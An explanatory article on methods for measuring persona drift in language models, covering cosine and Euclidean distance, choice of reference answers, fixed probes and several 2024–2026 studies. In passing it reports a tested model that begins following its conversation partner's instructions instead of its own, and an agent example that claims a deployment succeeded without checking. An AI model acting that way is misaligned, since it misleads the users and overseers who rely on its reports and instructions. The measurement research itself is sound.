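# Measuring persona drift with embedding, word-overlap and writing-style similarity

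## What the metrics compare and where they came from

A language model's persona is the character that its developer or user wants it to show in conversation. They often set it with a prompt, a short text before the conversation that describes the character, such as a Socratic tutor, a vampire or a student who cannot concentrate. Without such a prompt, the model still has a default persona, the helpful and rather careful assistant familiar from commercial chatbots. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) trace this default to post-training, when developers further train a model that can already predict text, using curated conversations and human feedback, to play one particular character.

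Both prompted personas and the trained assistant persona can drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) defines persona drift as "the progressive divergence of a model's behavior from its assigned role", which suits prompted personas. For the trained assistant, *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a change in the observable manner of the responses, relative to matched comparison contexts. It does not assume that the model has a lasting self or that an inner persona has changed. This caution is sensible for both kinds of persona, because comparing texts can only show a change in how the model expresses its persona during a conversation.

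In an invented example of persona drift, a prompt asks a model to play a retired lighthouse keeper who is gruff and suspicious of gadgets. Early on, the user asks how to spend a free Sunday, and the model answers, "Walk the shore before the wind turns. Leave the phone in a drawer, it'll only pester you." After forty exchanges about tax forms, the user asks again, and the model answers, "There are many great ways to enjoy a free Sunday! You could go for a walk, catch up with friends or try a new recipe." Both answers suggest a walk, but the second shows neither gruffness nor suspicion of gadgets.

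A trained persona can drift the other way, from impersonal to personal. Ding and colleagues describe a model that says it has no preferences in a fresh chat but names Python as its favourite language after a long programming session. They tested 23 models on the record of one such session. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answers were, the scores of 17 models fell by at least 0.30 points.

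### Four choices behind every score

Embedding, word-overlap and writing-style metrics compare some of a model's later responses with reference texts and return a number, which researchers interpret as drift. The number measures only how much the texts differ. What that difference means depends on which responses the researcher scored, which reference texts they were compared with, how the texts were represented and which distance was computed.

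It matters which responses are scored. A study can score the answers to a repeated question, every reply in the conversation, or a block of replies pooled together. It can also leave the responses out. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents a persona drift detector for coding agents that compares the *user's* prompts with short descriptions of good and bad working habits. Such a tool may well give a useful warning that a session is going wrong, but its score does not measure how the model's own manner has changed.

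For the lighthouse keeper, the reference could be the early answer about Sundays, a set of answers that a person wrote in the keeper's voice, or the text of the persona prompt. These references are not interchangeable. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) reports the cosine similarity of the same assistant text to a persona description and to the scenario of the conversation. In all three sets of conversations, the largest of which had 2,187, the text was more similar to the scenario. A reply may therefore have a low similarity to a persona description simply because it addresses the situation being discussed.

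The wording of the reference texts can also affect the results. Wang first wrote them as maxims, such as "simplicity over cleverness", and then rewrote them as first-person sentences about concrete tasks. On 100 synthetic prompts, half of them in line with good practice, the change raised the AUC from 0.51, which is about chance, to 0.79. AUC here is the probability that a random good prompt gets a better score than a random bad one.

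The next element is the representation, the form in which a computer holds the texts while it compares them. It can be the words themselves, a vector that reflects content, or counts of stylistic features such as punctuation and function words (stylometry). The distance is calculated from the representation alone, so it can't reflect anything the representation leaves out. The keeper's two answers share only the words "walk", "a" and "you", so a comparison of their words puts them far apart. A representation of subject matter would probably put them much closer, because both are suggestions for a day off.

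The distance measure turns two representations into one number. It is often the least important of the four choices, but it affects whether two published figures are comparable.

### Embeddings and cosine distance

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text. The model Wang uses, for instance, returns 1,024 numbers. Each list is a vector, an arrow from the origin into a space with one dimension per number. Developers train these models to place related texts close together, so that "the ferry was late" is nearer to "our boat was delayed" than to a recipe.

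Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, so dividing by it removes the effect of length. Cosine distance is one minus the result, so it is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

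In a two-dimensional example, u = (0.8, 0.6) represents an early answer and v = (0.6, 0.8) a late one. Each vector has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the denominator is 1. The numerator is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The cosine distance is therefore 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, and the angle between the vectors is about 16 degrees.

Some software returns the squared Euclidean distance instead, the square of the straight-line gap between the two arrowheads. Here that is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, exactly twice the cosine distance. The factor of two holds for any vectors of length 1:

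‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2 cos(u, v) = 2(1 − cos(u, v))

When vectors have length 1, cosine distance and squared Euclidean distance rank pairs of answers in the same order, so switching from one to the other adds no information. But the same pair of answers can appear as 0.04 in a paper that uses cosine distance, 0.08 in one that uses squared Euclidean distance, and 0.28 in one that uses Euclidean distance. If the vectors do not have length 1, the relation between the measures fails. Doubling v to (1.2, 1.6) leaves the cosine distance at 0.04 but raises the squared Euclidean distance to 1.16.

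Whether 0.04 is large depends on the embedding model and on how far apart two answers are when the persona has not changed.

### Fixed probes and ordinary turns

A fixed probe is a question the researcher asks at several points in a conversation, as with the free Sunday. Because the question stays the same, it cannot explain a change in the answer. The alternative is to score ordinary turns, the replies the model gives in the normal course of the conversation. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings in an exploratory analysis of whether the model's turns converged on the user's in spoken conversations about feminism. Ordinary turns are what users encounter, but each one answers a different question.

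The two approaches can give opposite results on the same conversations. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with different degrees of ADHD over 18 turns. At three points, the model filled in a questionnaire about itself, in effect a set of fixed probes, while three of the seven models rated the persona from the conversation. Both scales ran from 0 to 36. For personas with strong symptoms, the average self-report rose by 0.20 points between the sixth turn and the last, while the average conversation rating fell by 3.5.

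In a follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found the same split over nine turns. Self-reports stayed nearly flat, while ratings of the conversation fell by 4.0 points for the strongest student personas. When the researchers replaced the free-flowing conversation partner with a script that kept returning to lectures, group work and homework, the fall shrank to 0.1 points. The script may have kept the persona in place. It is also possible, as the researchers note, that an open conversation wanders away from situations in which trouble concentrating would show, so the raters have less to rate. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A script can also prompt the behaviour it is meant to observe, so the nearly flat ratings under the script are weaker evidence of a stable persona than they look.

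Fixed probes sometimes show drift. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, scored both probe answers and ordinary turns in dialogues of more than 100 rounds, with seven models and eight fictional characters. They cut each dialogue off at several points and asked the same test questions at each cut. The answers to personality questions became less like the character's and more like those of the same model with no persona, and ratings of the ordinary turns also fell. The dialogues were far longer than those in the ADHD studies, and the questions were different. Either difference might explain why the results disagree. It is probably best to take both measurements where possible.

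A probe asked inside a conversation becomes part of it and can affect the model's later replies. For example, a model that answers by describing itself as a lighthouse keeper may then keep to that role more closely. In a coding session, the question could also disrupt unfinished work. Ding and colleagues avoid this by copying the session, asking the probe only in the copy and then discarding the copy, so the answer can't influence the session or later answers. They asked 25 probes this way at 12 points in a session of 9,643 agent steps.

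### From word overlap to repeated questions

Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) provide an early example of word-overlap scoring in persona research in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, which introduced the PersonaChat dataset. To build it, they paired crowdworkers, gave each a profile of about five sentences ("I like to ski", "I recently got a cat") and had them chat in character, which produced 10,907 dialogues. They then had models produce the next utterance and scored the results partly with F1, which combines the share of the model's words that occur in the human's real reply with the share of the human's words that occur in the model's.

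Giving a model access to a persona profile raised its word-overlap score (F1) only from 0.168 to 0.172. In a separate test, people chatted with a model and then tried to pick its profile out of two. They were right 72% of the time when the model had access to the profile and 51% of the time, about chance, when it did not. F1 probably changed so little because a conversation can continue in many good ways, and a reply can be in character without sharing a word with the crowdworker's reply it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues call automated metrics "notoriously poor" for judging dialogue.

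PersonaChat was also not built to measure change over time. Its dialogues are short, and F1 compares each reply with a human's, never with the model's earlier behaviour. Luz de Araujo and colleagues decided against using corpora of this type as a source of long dialogues because they differ in length, topics, personas and how they were produced. They generated their own dialogues instead and measured persona fidelity with a judge model, a language model that grades responses against written criteria.

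*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that most resembles current drift tests. Two copies of one model talk for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation). One copy plays the user and the other is under test. Afterwards, the researchers return to each round, replace the user's message with a probe question, and have the tested copy answer that instead.

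A short Python function then gives the answer a score between 0 and 1. If the prompt was "Always reply in French", the probe might be a question about what to do in London as a tourist, and the function returns the probability that the answer is in French. It does not compare the answer with a reference answer or measure a distance. Averaged over 200 conversations, the scores of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model by Meta, fell markedly within the eight rounds. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instructions, which is a different failure from forgetting its own.

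This scoring is weak because someone has to write a function for every instruction, which is easy for an instruction to answer in French but hard for one to play a gruff lighthouse keeper. Later work kept the repeated questions but changed the scoring. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) replaces the functions with the cosine distance between the opening answer and the later one, while Ding and colleagues rely mainly on a judge model, backed by simple counts and checks of the text.

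### Why people use distance scores

The obvious reason to use these metrics instead of judge models is that they are cheaper to run. When Leins and colleagues measured drift with judge models, four judges rated each of 1,200 conversations at seven points, completing 33,600 questionnaires of 18 items each. An embedding model processes each text once, and every comparison after that is a simple calculation. Wang puts the cost of reproducing the whole *Nautilus Compass* evaluation at $3.50, about a fourteenth of the cost of a comparable set-up with GPT-4o as judge.

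Distance scores can be computed from a transcript alone, so they also work on models whose internals outsiders cannot see. Lu and colleagues measure drift more directly, by tracking how far a model's internal activations move from the default Assistant. This requires the model's weights, which the companies behind most commercial chatbots do not release.

Embedding distances are also repeatable. The same version of an embedding model always gives the same distance for the same two texts, whereas two judges may disagree. *Stable Personas* reports that agreement among its three judge models fell from 0.83 at the sixth turn to 0.69 at the eighteenth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The judges were therefore least reliable late in the conversations, where reliable judgments matter most for studying drift. A distance avoids this problem, though it can still measure something other than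 drift.

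## Choosing the reference answers

The same response can be far from one set of reference texts, or reference set, and close to another, and both distances can be correct. For example, the lighthouse keeper's late answer about Sundays may be far from the keeper's first answer but close to what the model writes with no persona.

Researchers use at least six kinds of reference, which suit different questions.

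| Reference | Question it suits |
|---|---|
| The model's answer to the same probe before the conversation | Has the conversation changed how the model answers this question? |
| The model's early turns | Has its manner changed since the conversation got going? |
| Exemplars or anchor texts that a person wrote | Does the response resemble what the writer had in mind? |
| The same model without the persona | Is the persona fading into the model's default manner? |
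| Other personas played by the same model | Is this still recognisably one persona and not another? |
| A corpus of human dialogue | Does the model converse as people do? |

### The model's own earlier answers

Drift in the strict sense is a change over a conversation, so the natural reference is the model's answer to the same probe before the conversation starts. Luo and Laban use three probes, about the values that guide the persona's decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it at this stage of life. They collect one answer to each beforehand. Later they repeat the questions in a separate call that includes the persona prompt and the history so far, so the probes never enter the conversation. Both times they set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to 0.

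Using the model's own first answers as the reference keeps the question, the persona prompt and the settings constant, and it works even if nobody has described the persona in detail. But it measures only whether the persona stays the same, so a model that wrongly plays the keeper as chirpy from the first answer and never changes gets a drift score of zero. The length of the context before the later answers might change them too, whatever the text says. Ding and colleagues therefore also ask their probe questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

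A single answer is an unreliable reference. Suppose that a model playing the keeper answers the Sunday question five times before the conversation, recommending a walk four times and complaining about tourists once. Late in the conversation, it again recommends a walk. This answer's distances from the four similar answers are 0.12, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.15, and its distance from the complaint is 0.38. A researcher who had saved only the complaint would report serious drift, while one who had saved all five answers would get an average distance of 0.18.

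Setting the temperature to 0 makes the answer more repeatable, but it can still be an unusual one, and a trivial difference in context can change how the answer opens and therefore what follows. Unusual references matter less in Luo and Laban's own experiment, which compares two ways of presenting the history to the model. They average over 50 personas with three conversations each, so unusual references should affect both sides about equally. But the differences they found, between 0.006 and 0.042, are small enough that one unusual reference could outweigh them in a single conversation.

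With several references, the researcher has to decide how to combine them. If the vectors r₁ to rₙ have length 1 and m is their average, the mean cosine distance of a later vector v, also of length 1, from the references is

mean distance = 1 − v · m

The cosine distance from the average vector itself is

distance from the average = 1 − (v · m) / ‖m‖

The distance from the average reference is normally smaller than the mean distance to the references, because the average of several different unit vectors is shorter than 1. With references (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) and a late answer identical to the second, the mean distance is 0.02 and the distance from the average is 0.01. The gap grows as the references become more varied, so a paper should state which formula it uses. Another option is to average only the few nearest references, which suits a persona with several good answers to a question,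 since a response need only resemble one of them.

The reference answers also need to say something substantive. If a persona replies "I'd rather not say" both before and after a conversation, the distance between its answers is zero. *PICon* (2026), a framework that tests personas by interrogating them, treats such evasions as making consistency "unmeasurable rather than high". The trained assistant is an exception, because "I don't have preferences" may be the manner being studied.

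Sometimes the model's own account of a persona is the only reference available, such as when a developer builds a simulated user from one short chat. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the persona an 18-item personality questionnaire five times, shuffling the items each time, and takes the median score for each of six traits. It then correlates this self-report with the persona's choices in 30 scenarios and with its answers to 18 open questions. For 75 well-known people and characters, ratings from an online community were also available, and the self-reports correlated with them at 0.62 on average.

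That is respectable agreement, but the same model produces both the self-report and the behaviour, so both may reflect the model's habits. Correlation also doesn't detect a uniform shift. If every trait score fell by one point during a conversation, the correlation with the original self-report would not change. The method was designed to compare ways of building a persona and would need changes to measure drift.

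Using early turns as the reference is convenient for old transcripts because nothing has to be collected beforehand, but it assumes that the persona was intact at the start. Ding and colleagues found drift already present at their first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through the session. Lu and colleagues measured activations and found that some conversations about philosophy and therapy began further from the default assistant than others, and that some writing conversations began away from it and then moved back. A researcher who used the opening turns of such a writing conversation as the reference would record the model's return to its normal persona as drift.

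### Texts that a person wrote

Exemplars don't depend on how the model behaved at the start, so they can reveal a persona that was wrong from the first turn. But the score depends on how someone wrote them. *Nautilus Compass*, which Wang released in May 2026, has the clearest figures on this effect. Its reference set for users' prompts has 25 anchor texts about good working habits and 35 about bad ones, such as claiming success without checking. If the score falls below a threshold, the program adds a warning to the text that the agent receives.

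Wang changed the design step by step and measured the AUC on the same 100 synthetic prompts each time.

| Design, with each change added to the previous ones | AUC |
|---|---|
| Anchors written as maxims, with a small embedding model for Chinese | 0.51 |
| Anchors rewritten as first-person descriptions of tasks | 0.79 |
| Average over the three closest anchors instead of all of them | 0.79 |
| Larger multilingual embedding model | 0.84 |
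| Ten more anchors, based on prompts that the program had misclassified | 0.92 |

Rewriting the anchors added 0.29 and changing the embedding model added 0.04, so Wang concludes that anchor design matters more than model choice. That is believable, but much of the gap comes from starting with the maxims, which were unusually poor anchors. In a separate comparison, the larger embedding model reached 0.75 with a generic list of bad-habit keywords as anchors. Going from 0.75 to 0.84 is a gain of 0.09, which is still more than the embedding model added but far less than 0.29. Wang also compared only two embedding models.

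The 0.92 figure is too optimistic for new prompts because the last ten anchors came from errors on the test prompts. Wang acknowledges this and gives 0.83 for a separate set of prompts, taken from real coding sessions and labelled by a language model. The body of the paper describes how Wang built that set but leaves its results for a later release, so readers can't see how Wang got the 0.83.

All these figures measure how well the program sorts users' prompts, not the model's responses. Wang's project page gives the example of a user who tells Claude never to claim that a deployment worked without checking. Fifty prompts later, Claude makes that claim without checking. The failure is in Claude's reply, and the prompt before it may have been an innocent request to deploy the software. A user who asks the agent to skip the tests can also trigger a warning even if the agent refuses. An AUC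 of 0.83 for prompts therefore does not show that the program detects persona drift that well.

Wang tested whether the warnings improve responses, using 20 problematic prompts and six models. The average score from a judge model rose by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is well within chance variation. The only statistically significant change among the four measures was a 0.07 improvement in resistance to invented claims about earlier agreements.

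References can match a text on subject instead of conduct. Before the last step, the program had missed 23 of the 50 bad prompts. These tended to be about the agent's memory system, which made them similar to both good and bad anchors. Reference answers for the lighthouse keeper could fail in the same way. If they are all about boats and weather, a gruff answer about tax forms will be far from all of them, while a cheerful answer about sailing may be close. The simplest remedy is to write reference answers to the probes themselves.

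Exemplars can also reward copying. If the persona prompt contains the line about leaving the phone in a drawer and an exemplar repeats it, a model can raise its similarity score by reciting the line, even if the rest of the answer is out of character. Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Eval4Sim*, warn of a related problem: a simulated speaker keeps announcing its persona with phrases such as "As a teacher, I...", which makes the persona easy to identify but the conversation unnatural. A researcher can reduce the risk of copying by keeping exemplars out of the prompt and writing several differently worded ones for each probe. Answers with unusually high similarity are also worth reading to check for copied lines.

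### The same model without the persona

A large distance from the first answer does not show what the persona changed into. The score might be the same whether the keeper became a pirate or a polite assistant. Comparing the responses with those the same model gives without the persona prompt helps to tell these cases apart.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues made this comparison in *Persistent Personas?*, which they presented at the EACL conference in March 2026. They ran dialogues of over 100 rounds with seven models. Some dialogues consisted of interview questions about the character, and others of everyday requests, such as recipes and travel plans. They put the same pool of user messages to the models without a persona. They tested the models at ten points, from an empty history to the full dialogue, with the temperature at 0.

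Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured the growing similarity to no-persona responses in two ways, neither of which was embedding distance.

One measure compares personality scores. The models answered open questions from a personality interview, and a judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5 on the Big Five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. The researchers averaged the absolute differences between the persona's scores and those of the model without a persona, then rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. This difference shrank over the dialogues, particularly in those with everyday requests. The judge was reasonably reliable for this purpose, since on 50 answers it gave the same score as a human rater 62% of the time and was within one point 88% of the time.

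The other measure counts word patterns. A program called Spotlight looked for sets of tokens (words or parts of words) that distinguished persona answers from no-persona answers when there was no preceding dialogue. For Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, one persona pattern was "Gaston" together with "fights". One no-persona pattern was "As", "an" and "AI". As the dialogues went on, persona patterns became rarer and no-persona patterns more common. The researchers also ran a new Spotlight search on the answers given after the full dialogues. It found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start (95% confidence interval 36.5% to 45.7%).

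Persona patterns may have become less common partly because the models copied less from their prompts. Gaston's persona prompt includes the catchphrase "No one fights like Gaston", so a model that stops quoting it loses a persona pattern without necessarily playing the character any worse. But less copying can't explain why no-persona patterns became more common, or why the personality scores converged. The results are good evidence that these models were returning to their default manner.

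Anyone who uses this reference should also run the no-persona model through a conversation of the same length, because long dialogues change its answers too. In the dialogues with everyday requests, the quality of general answers eventually fell both with and without a persona. Comparing late persona answers only with fresh no-persona answers can make this shared decline look like a change in the persona.

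Removing the prompt does not remove a trained default persona, so researchers cannot collect reference answers from the model without the persona. The closest substitute is the same model's answers in a fresh chat, which amount to answers collected before the conversation.

### Other personas and human conversations

Answers from other personas help show whether a distance is large. In Luo and Laban's data, when GPT-4o-mini played both speakers, the average cosine distance was 0.09 within a persona and 0.50 between personas. A shift of 0.04 is small compared with the gap between those averages. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the other speaker, the distance within a persona rose to 0.34, while the distance between personas stayed at 0.50. The conversation partner can therefore make one persona's conversations differ about two-thirds as much as conversations from different personas.

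These gaps may exaggerate how distinct the characters are. Luo and Laban's personas come with their own concerns, such as retirement or a legal problem, and the embeddings cover everything the persona says in a conversation. Different personas' conversations will often be far apart simply because they are about different topics.

In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) controlled for topic by having language models play eight types of customer, including an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, in the same set of customer-service scenarios. They compared the writing style of every pair of conversations and calculated the AUC. Same-persona and different-persona pairs cover the same mix of topics, so topic should not favour either group. When they shuffled the persona labels, the AUC fell to about 0.5, as expected.

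A high AUC shows that the personas are distinct from each other, but not that any of them is right. All eight customers could drift and remain easy to separate. To measure drift, a researcher would have to check whether each persona's late responses are still closer to its own early responses than to any other persona's. Zhang, Tan and colleagues run a similar test, though not over time, by checking that a persona's behaviour fits its own self-report better than any other persona's.

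A corpus of human dialogue can help researchers judge whether a simulation is lifelike. Bao and colleagues, for example, compare simulated conversations with PersonaChat and lower the score if a persona is too distinctive or too bland. But such a corpus is a poor reference for drift in one conversation, because it contains no record of how that persona began.

### Fixed and moving references

A reference answer can stay fixed or change during the conversation. A fixed reference might be the answer given before the conversation, used at every checkpoint. A changing reference is commonly the previous answer.

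The two references can lead to opposite conclusions about a slow drift. In this invented example, the embedding of the keeper's answer to the same probe rotates 6 degrees in the same direction at every checkpoint. The researcher counts a cosine distance above 0.10 as drift.

| Checkpoint | Angle from the first answer | Distance from the first answer | Distance from the previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
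| 1 | 6° | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 12° | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 24° | 0.086 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 30° | 0.134 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 48° | 0.331 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 60° | 0.500 | 0.005 |

With the fixed reference, the score passes the threshold at the fifth checkpoint and reaches 0.500 at the tenth. With the previous answer as the reference, the score stays at 0.005 throughout, and the researcher concludes that the persona is stable.

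Adding up the small steps does not fix this, because ten steps of 0.0055 come to only 0.055, about a ninth of the total distance. For small angles, cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle, so dividing a turn into ten equal parts makes each distance about a hundredth of the whole. In practice, random variation between answers would raise the values in both columns, but it would not make those in the last column trend upward.

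A reference that averages the last five or ten answers has the same weakness in a milder form, and so does a set of exemplars updated every month with recent replies that seemed good. If those replies have drifted slightly, the new exemplars include the drift, and the next month's replies are compared with them.

Moving references are still useful for finding sudden changes. If the keeper's manner changes abruptly at one checkpoint, the distance from the previous answer jumps there and then drops back, which shows when the change happened. The drop does not mean that the persona recovered. Checking that requires the distance from the fixed reference.

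### Collecting a reference set

For most drift measurements, the best main reference is a set of the model's own answers to fixed probes, collected before the conversation. The following procedure avoids most of the failures above.

1. **Choose the probes.** Pick questions whose answers reveal the persona and try each one several times. Replace a question if the model mostly evades it, unless evasion is part of the persona.
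2. **Collect several answers to each probe.** Five is a reasonable minimum and ten is better, since ten answers give 45 pairs to compare. Start a fresh session for every answer. Use the same model version, persona prompt and temperature as in the later test, because extra randomness on one side can pass for drift.
3. **Collect the same number without the persona prompt.** These answers will help to show whether a later change is a return to the default manner. For a trained persona, skip this step.
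4. **Read the answers before using them.** If many are out of character, fix the persona prompt and start again. Do not delete the odd weak answer to tidy up the set, because that makes the model look more uniform than it is, and ordinary later answers will then seem too far away.
5. **Set some answers aside.** Score them against the rest as if they came from later in the conversation, for a first idea of the distance without drift. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar precaution by running its frozen reference again with a new random seed to set the noise floor.
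6. **Freeze and date the set.** Save the full texts as well as the vectors, since vectors from one embedding model are useless with another. Record the model version, prompt and settings alongside them. Wang's software also stores a digital fingerprint of the anchor file, which reveals any later edit. If the model or the persona prompt changes, collect a new set under a new date and keep the old one, so that the two versions can still be compared.

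## Comparing content with sentence embeddings and word overlap

Sentence embeddings compare roughly what a later answer and its references are about, while word overlap compares which words they contain.

### How a text becomes one vector

An embedding model first splits a text into tokens and gives each token a starting vector. Its layers then adjust every vector according to the surrounding tokens, so "shore" gets one vector in "walk the shore" and another in "shore up the wall". Finally, the model combines the token vectors into a single vector for the whole text. This last step, pooling, is usually a plain average:

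m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the vectors of the n tokens. The software then normally rescales m to length 1.

Averaging token vectors gives every token equal weight, which *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. As a crude example, suppose each neutral token has the vector (1, 0) and each gruff token has the vector (0, 1). A ten-token answer with two gruff tokens averages to (0.8, 0.2), which is at a cosine distance of 0.030 from a wholly neutral answer. A fifty-token answer with two gruff tokens averages to (0.96, 0.04), and the distance falls to 0.0009. In a real model, the gruff words would also affect the vectors of the words around them, so the dilution would not follow token counts so strictly, but averaging could still easily hide a persona that shows only in occasional phrases.

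Another method, max pooling, takes the highest value in each dimension, which preserves rare signals but lets one odd token have a large effect. Some models use only the first or the last token's vector. The best choice depends on the model and its training. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared pooling methods in *Sentence-BERT*. The choice made less than two points' difference under one training method, but under another, max pooling scored 69.9 and averaging scored 87.4. *ReverseEOL* (2026), which prompts general language models to condense a text into one word, got its best results from the last token. Keeping the pooling method that came with the model is safest.

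Averaging also discards information about how the token vectors are spread out, so two quite different texts can have nearly the same average. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured this on a scale from 0 to 1, where a high score means that two texts have nearly the same average despite different spreads. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the language model BERT scored 0.396 on average, while GTE-base, an embedding model made by training BERT further, scored 0.018. Most of the embedding models they tested scored lower than the models they were made from, but all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored higher, rising from 0.242 to 0.313. With a well-trained embedding model, averaging is therefore probably a smaller concern than what the model learned to treat as similar.

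Reimers and Gurevych measured how much that training matters by comparing cosine similarities with people's ratings of how alike two sentences were. Averaging plain BERT's vectors gave a mean correlation of 0.55 over seven test sets, below the 0.61 from averaging GloVe vectors, an older kind that gives each word one fixed vector. Training BERT on about a million sentence pairs, labelled by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, raised the correlation to 0.75. This training doesn't reward a model for giving two sentences similar vectors because both are gruff.

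A vector can also contain information that hardly affects the cosine. Reimers and Gurevych found that plain BERT vectors did badly when compared by cosine, which weights all dimensions equally, but reasonably well when a classifier could learn which dimensions to use. Similarly, a classifier might be able to detect gruffness from an embedding even if gruffness hardly changes the cosine distance.

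An embedding model can be trained to measure the kind of similarity that matters, but it may not transfer to new material. Reimers and Gurevych trained one to detect whether two arguments made the same claim for the same reason. Its correlation with human labels was 0.74 when the training data covered all three topics (gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty), but 0.51 on a topic left out of training. A model trained on a handful of personas could also do worse on a new persona.

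### Sentence, turn or conversation

The researcher also has to decide how much text goes into each vector. Single sentences can show where in an answer the manner changes, but a sentence such as "Aye" contains little information for the model to encode. One turn is the natural unit for answers to a probe. A whole conversation gives a more stable vector, but it depends heavily on the topic.

If several turns go into one score, the order of averaging and comparing matters, as it does with several references. Suppose the reference is (1, 0), three of the keeper's turns match it exactly and a fourth is at (0, 1). The four distances are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.25. Averaging the vectors first gives (0.75, 0.25), which is only 0.05 from the reference. Joining the turns into one long text has a similar effect and gives longer turns more weight. To find out whether a persona occasionally slips,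 it is better to embed the turns separately and keep the individual distances.

Embedding models also accept a limited number of tokens, and some software cuts off the rest of a long text without warning. In a drift study, this would remove the end of the conversation, where drift is most likely to show.

BERTScore avoids pooling by matching each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and combining these similarities into one score. *Wiki-Talkie* (Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues, October 2026) used it on comments that models wrote in place of real Wikipedia editors. The raw scores were about 0.84 to 0.85 in every condition, but when rescaled so that 0 is roughly the score for unrelated sentences, they hovered around zero and never exceeded 0.105. A raw score of 0.84 can therefore indicate little more similarity than unrelated sentences have, and the same caution applies to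 cosine similarities between sentence embeddings.

### Three probes in SPASM

SPASM is the clearest example of embedding distance as a drift score. Luo and Laban (Findings of ACL 2026) built it to generate synthetic conversations in which one model plays a client with a persona and a problem, and another plays the person the client talks to. SPASM draws the client's age, occupation, city, problem area, emotional state and conversational habits at random. One model call rejects implausible combinations, such as an 18-year-old student planning a pension, and another turns each remaining combination into a short description.

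The probes about values, stress and motivation have the labels concerns, emotion and motivation. The concerns probe asks, "What values or principles guide how you make decisions in this situation?" If A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ the answer at turn t and E the embedding model, the drift score is

driftₜ = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

Luo and Laban intended the probes to be independent of the topic of conversation, but the words "in this situation" can make the answers depend on it. A client who has gone from discussing debt to discussing a quarrel with a sister might reasonably name different principles without having changed character.

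They used the score to compare two ways of showing a model the conversation so far. The first is the standard chat format, which labels each line as the user's or the assistant's. When two models talk to each other, these labels can lead them to mix up the speakers. The second records who said each line, then labels the lines for each model as its own or its partner's. They tested both on the same 50 personas, with at most 20 utterances per conversation, and kept everything else the same.

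The relabelled history gave lower average drift in all nine comparisons. The table shows each reduction and its Cohen's d, which is the reduction divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Model playing both speakers | Concerns | Emotion | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.024 (d = 0.30) | 0.042 (d = 0.75) | 0.031 (d = 0.55) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.036 (d = 0.41) | 0.031 (d = 0.27) | 0.006 (d = 0.05) |
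| Qwen-Plus | 0.032 (d = 0.38) | 0.032 (d = 0.41) | 0.008 (d = 0.11) |

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the effects range from negligible to fairly large. The same reduction gives a smaller d when the scores vary more. A reduction of 0.031 is a medium effect for GPT-4o-mini's motivation answers but a small one for DeepSeek's emotion answers, because DeepSeek's scores varied about twice as much.

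All of the nine differences except DeepSeek's on motivation (p = 0.46) were statistically significant. However, the p-values are a poor guide to the size of the differences. Qwen's difference was small (d = 0.11) with p < 0.001, while GPT-4o-mini's was larger (d = 0.30) with p = 0.014. A test that pairs matching conversations could produce this pattern if the differences within the Qwen pairs were small but all in the same direction.

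Luo and Laban also summarise drift over a whole conversation as the area under the curve of drift against turns, where a lower area means less drift. They abbreviate this to AUC, but it is a different measure from the AUC that measures how well a score separates two groups.

In the same study, Luo and Laban also checked for echoing, where one speaker takes over the other's role. In one example, a client who wants help with financial planning starts giving the advice instead, asking, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Human annotators read a sample of the conversations with the usual history and every conversation with the relabelled history. With the relabelled history, the rate of echoing fell to zero, from 82% for GPT-4o-mini talking to itself, 41% for DeepSeek and 19% for Qwen.

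When echoing, a failure obvious to readers, disappeared, the drift scores averaged over the three probes fell by only about 0.024 for both DeepSeek and Qwen, although echoing had been twice as common with DeepSeek. This is probably because each probe is a separate question asked with the persona prompt in place, so a model can describe itself as an anxious client just after talking like a financial adviser.

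### Persona retrieval from whole conversations

Luo and Laban also tested whether they could identify a persona from the embedding of a whole conversation. They generated ten conversations for each of 500 personas in each of nine model pairings, for a total of 45,000. They joined the client's messages from each conversation into one text and embedded it with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

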